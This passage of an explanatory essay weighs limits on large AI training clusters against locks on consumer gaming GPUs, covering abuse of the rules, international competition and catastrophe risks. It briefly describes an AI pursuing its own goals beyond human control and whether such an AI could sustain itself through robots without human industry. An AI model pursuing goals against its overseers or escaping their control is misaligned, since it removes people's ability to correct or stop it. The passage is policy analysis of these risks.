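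Limits on large clusters could also strengthen the companies and officials who control access to them. Sastry and colleagues warn that businesses might use the rules against competitors, and that governments might use them to suppress dissent. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would stop any one of them from acting recklessly, but would let any of them block useful work. A country that adopted limits alone might fall behind its rivals. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought the United States could pause for a while without falling behind, because it had about five times as much compute as China in June 2025.

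Supporters of the proposals accept these drawbacks because they fear two kinds of catastrophe. In one, someone uses a capable AI to create a weapon. Restricting the weapon's materials might prevent this while burdening ordinary computer users less. In the other, the AI pursues goals of its own and people can't stop it. Pilz and colleagues note that this would undermine the defense they hope for, since the leading companies couldn't trust their own strongest models either. If those companies held back, cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful create the same kind of AI.

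Hardware requirements also affect how dangerous an uncontrolled AI would be. Byrnes asks whether such an AI could survive without human industry by building robots from salvaged parts. An AI that needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control each robot would depend on people to make chips and supply electricity, while one that needed only a single gaming card per robot would have much less reason to keep civilization running.

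The case for cluster limits is therefore stronger than the case for locking gaming cards today. Cluster limits affect few people, apply to the machines that train the most capable models, and are most useful if they start early. Locks on home computers would affect millions of people to prevent harms that current home models probably can't cause. But locks would take years to introduce, because companies would have to design the chips and owners would have to replace their cards. If a government started only after a breakthrough in efficiency, tens of millions of unlocked gaming PCs would already be in use.
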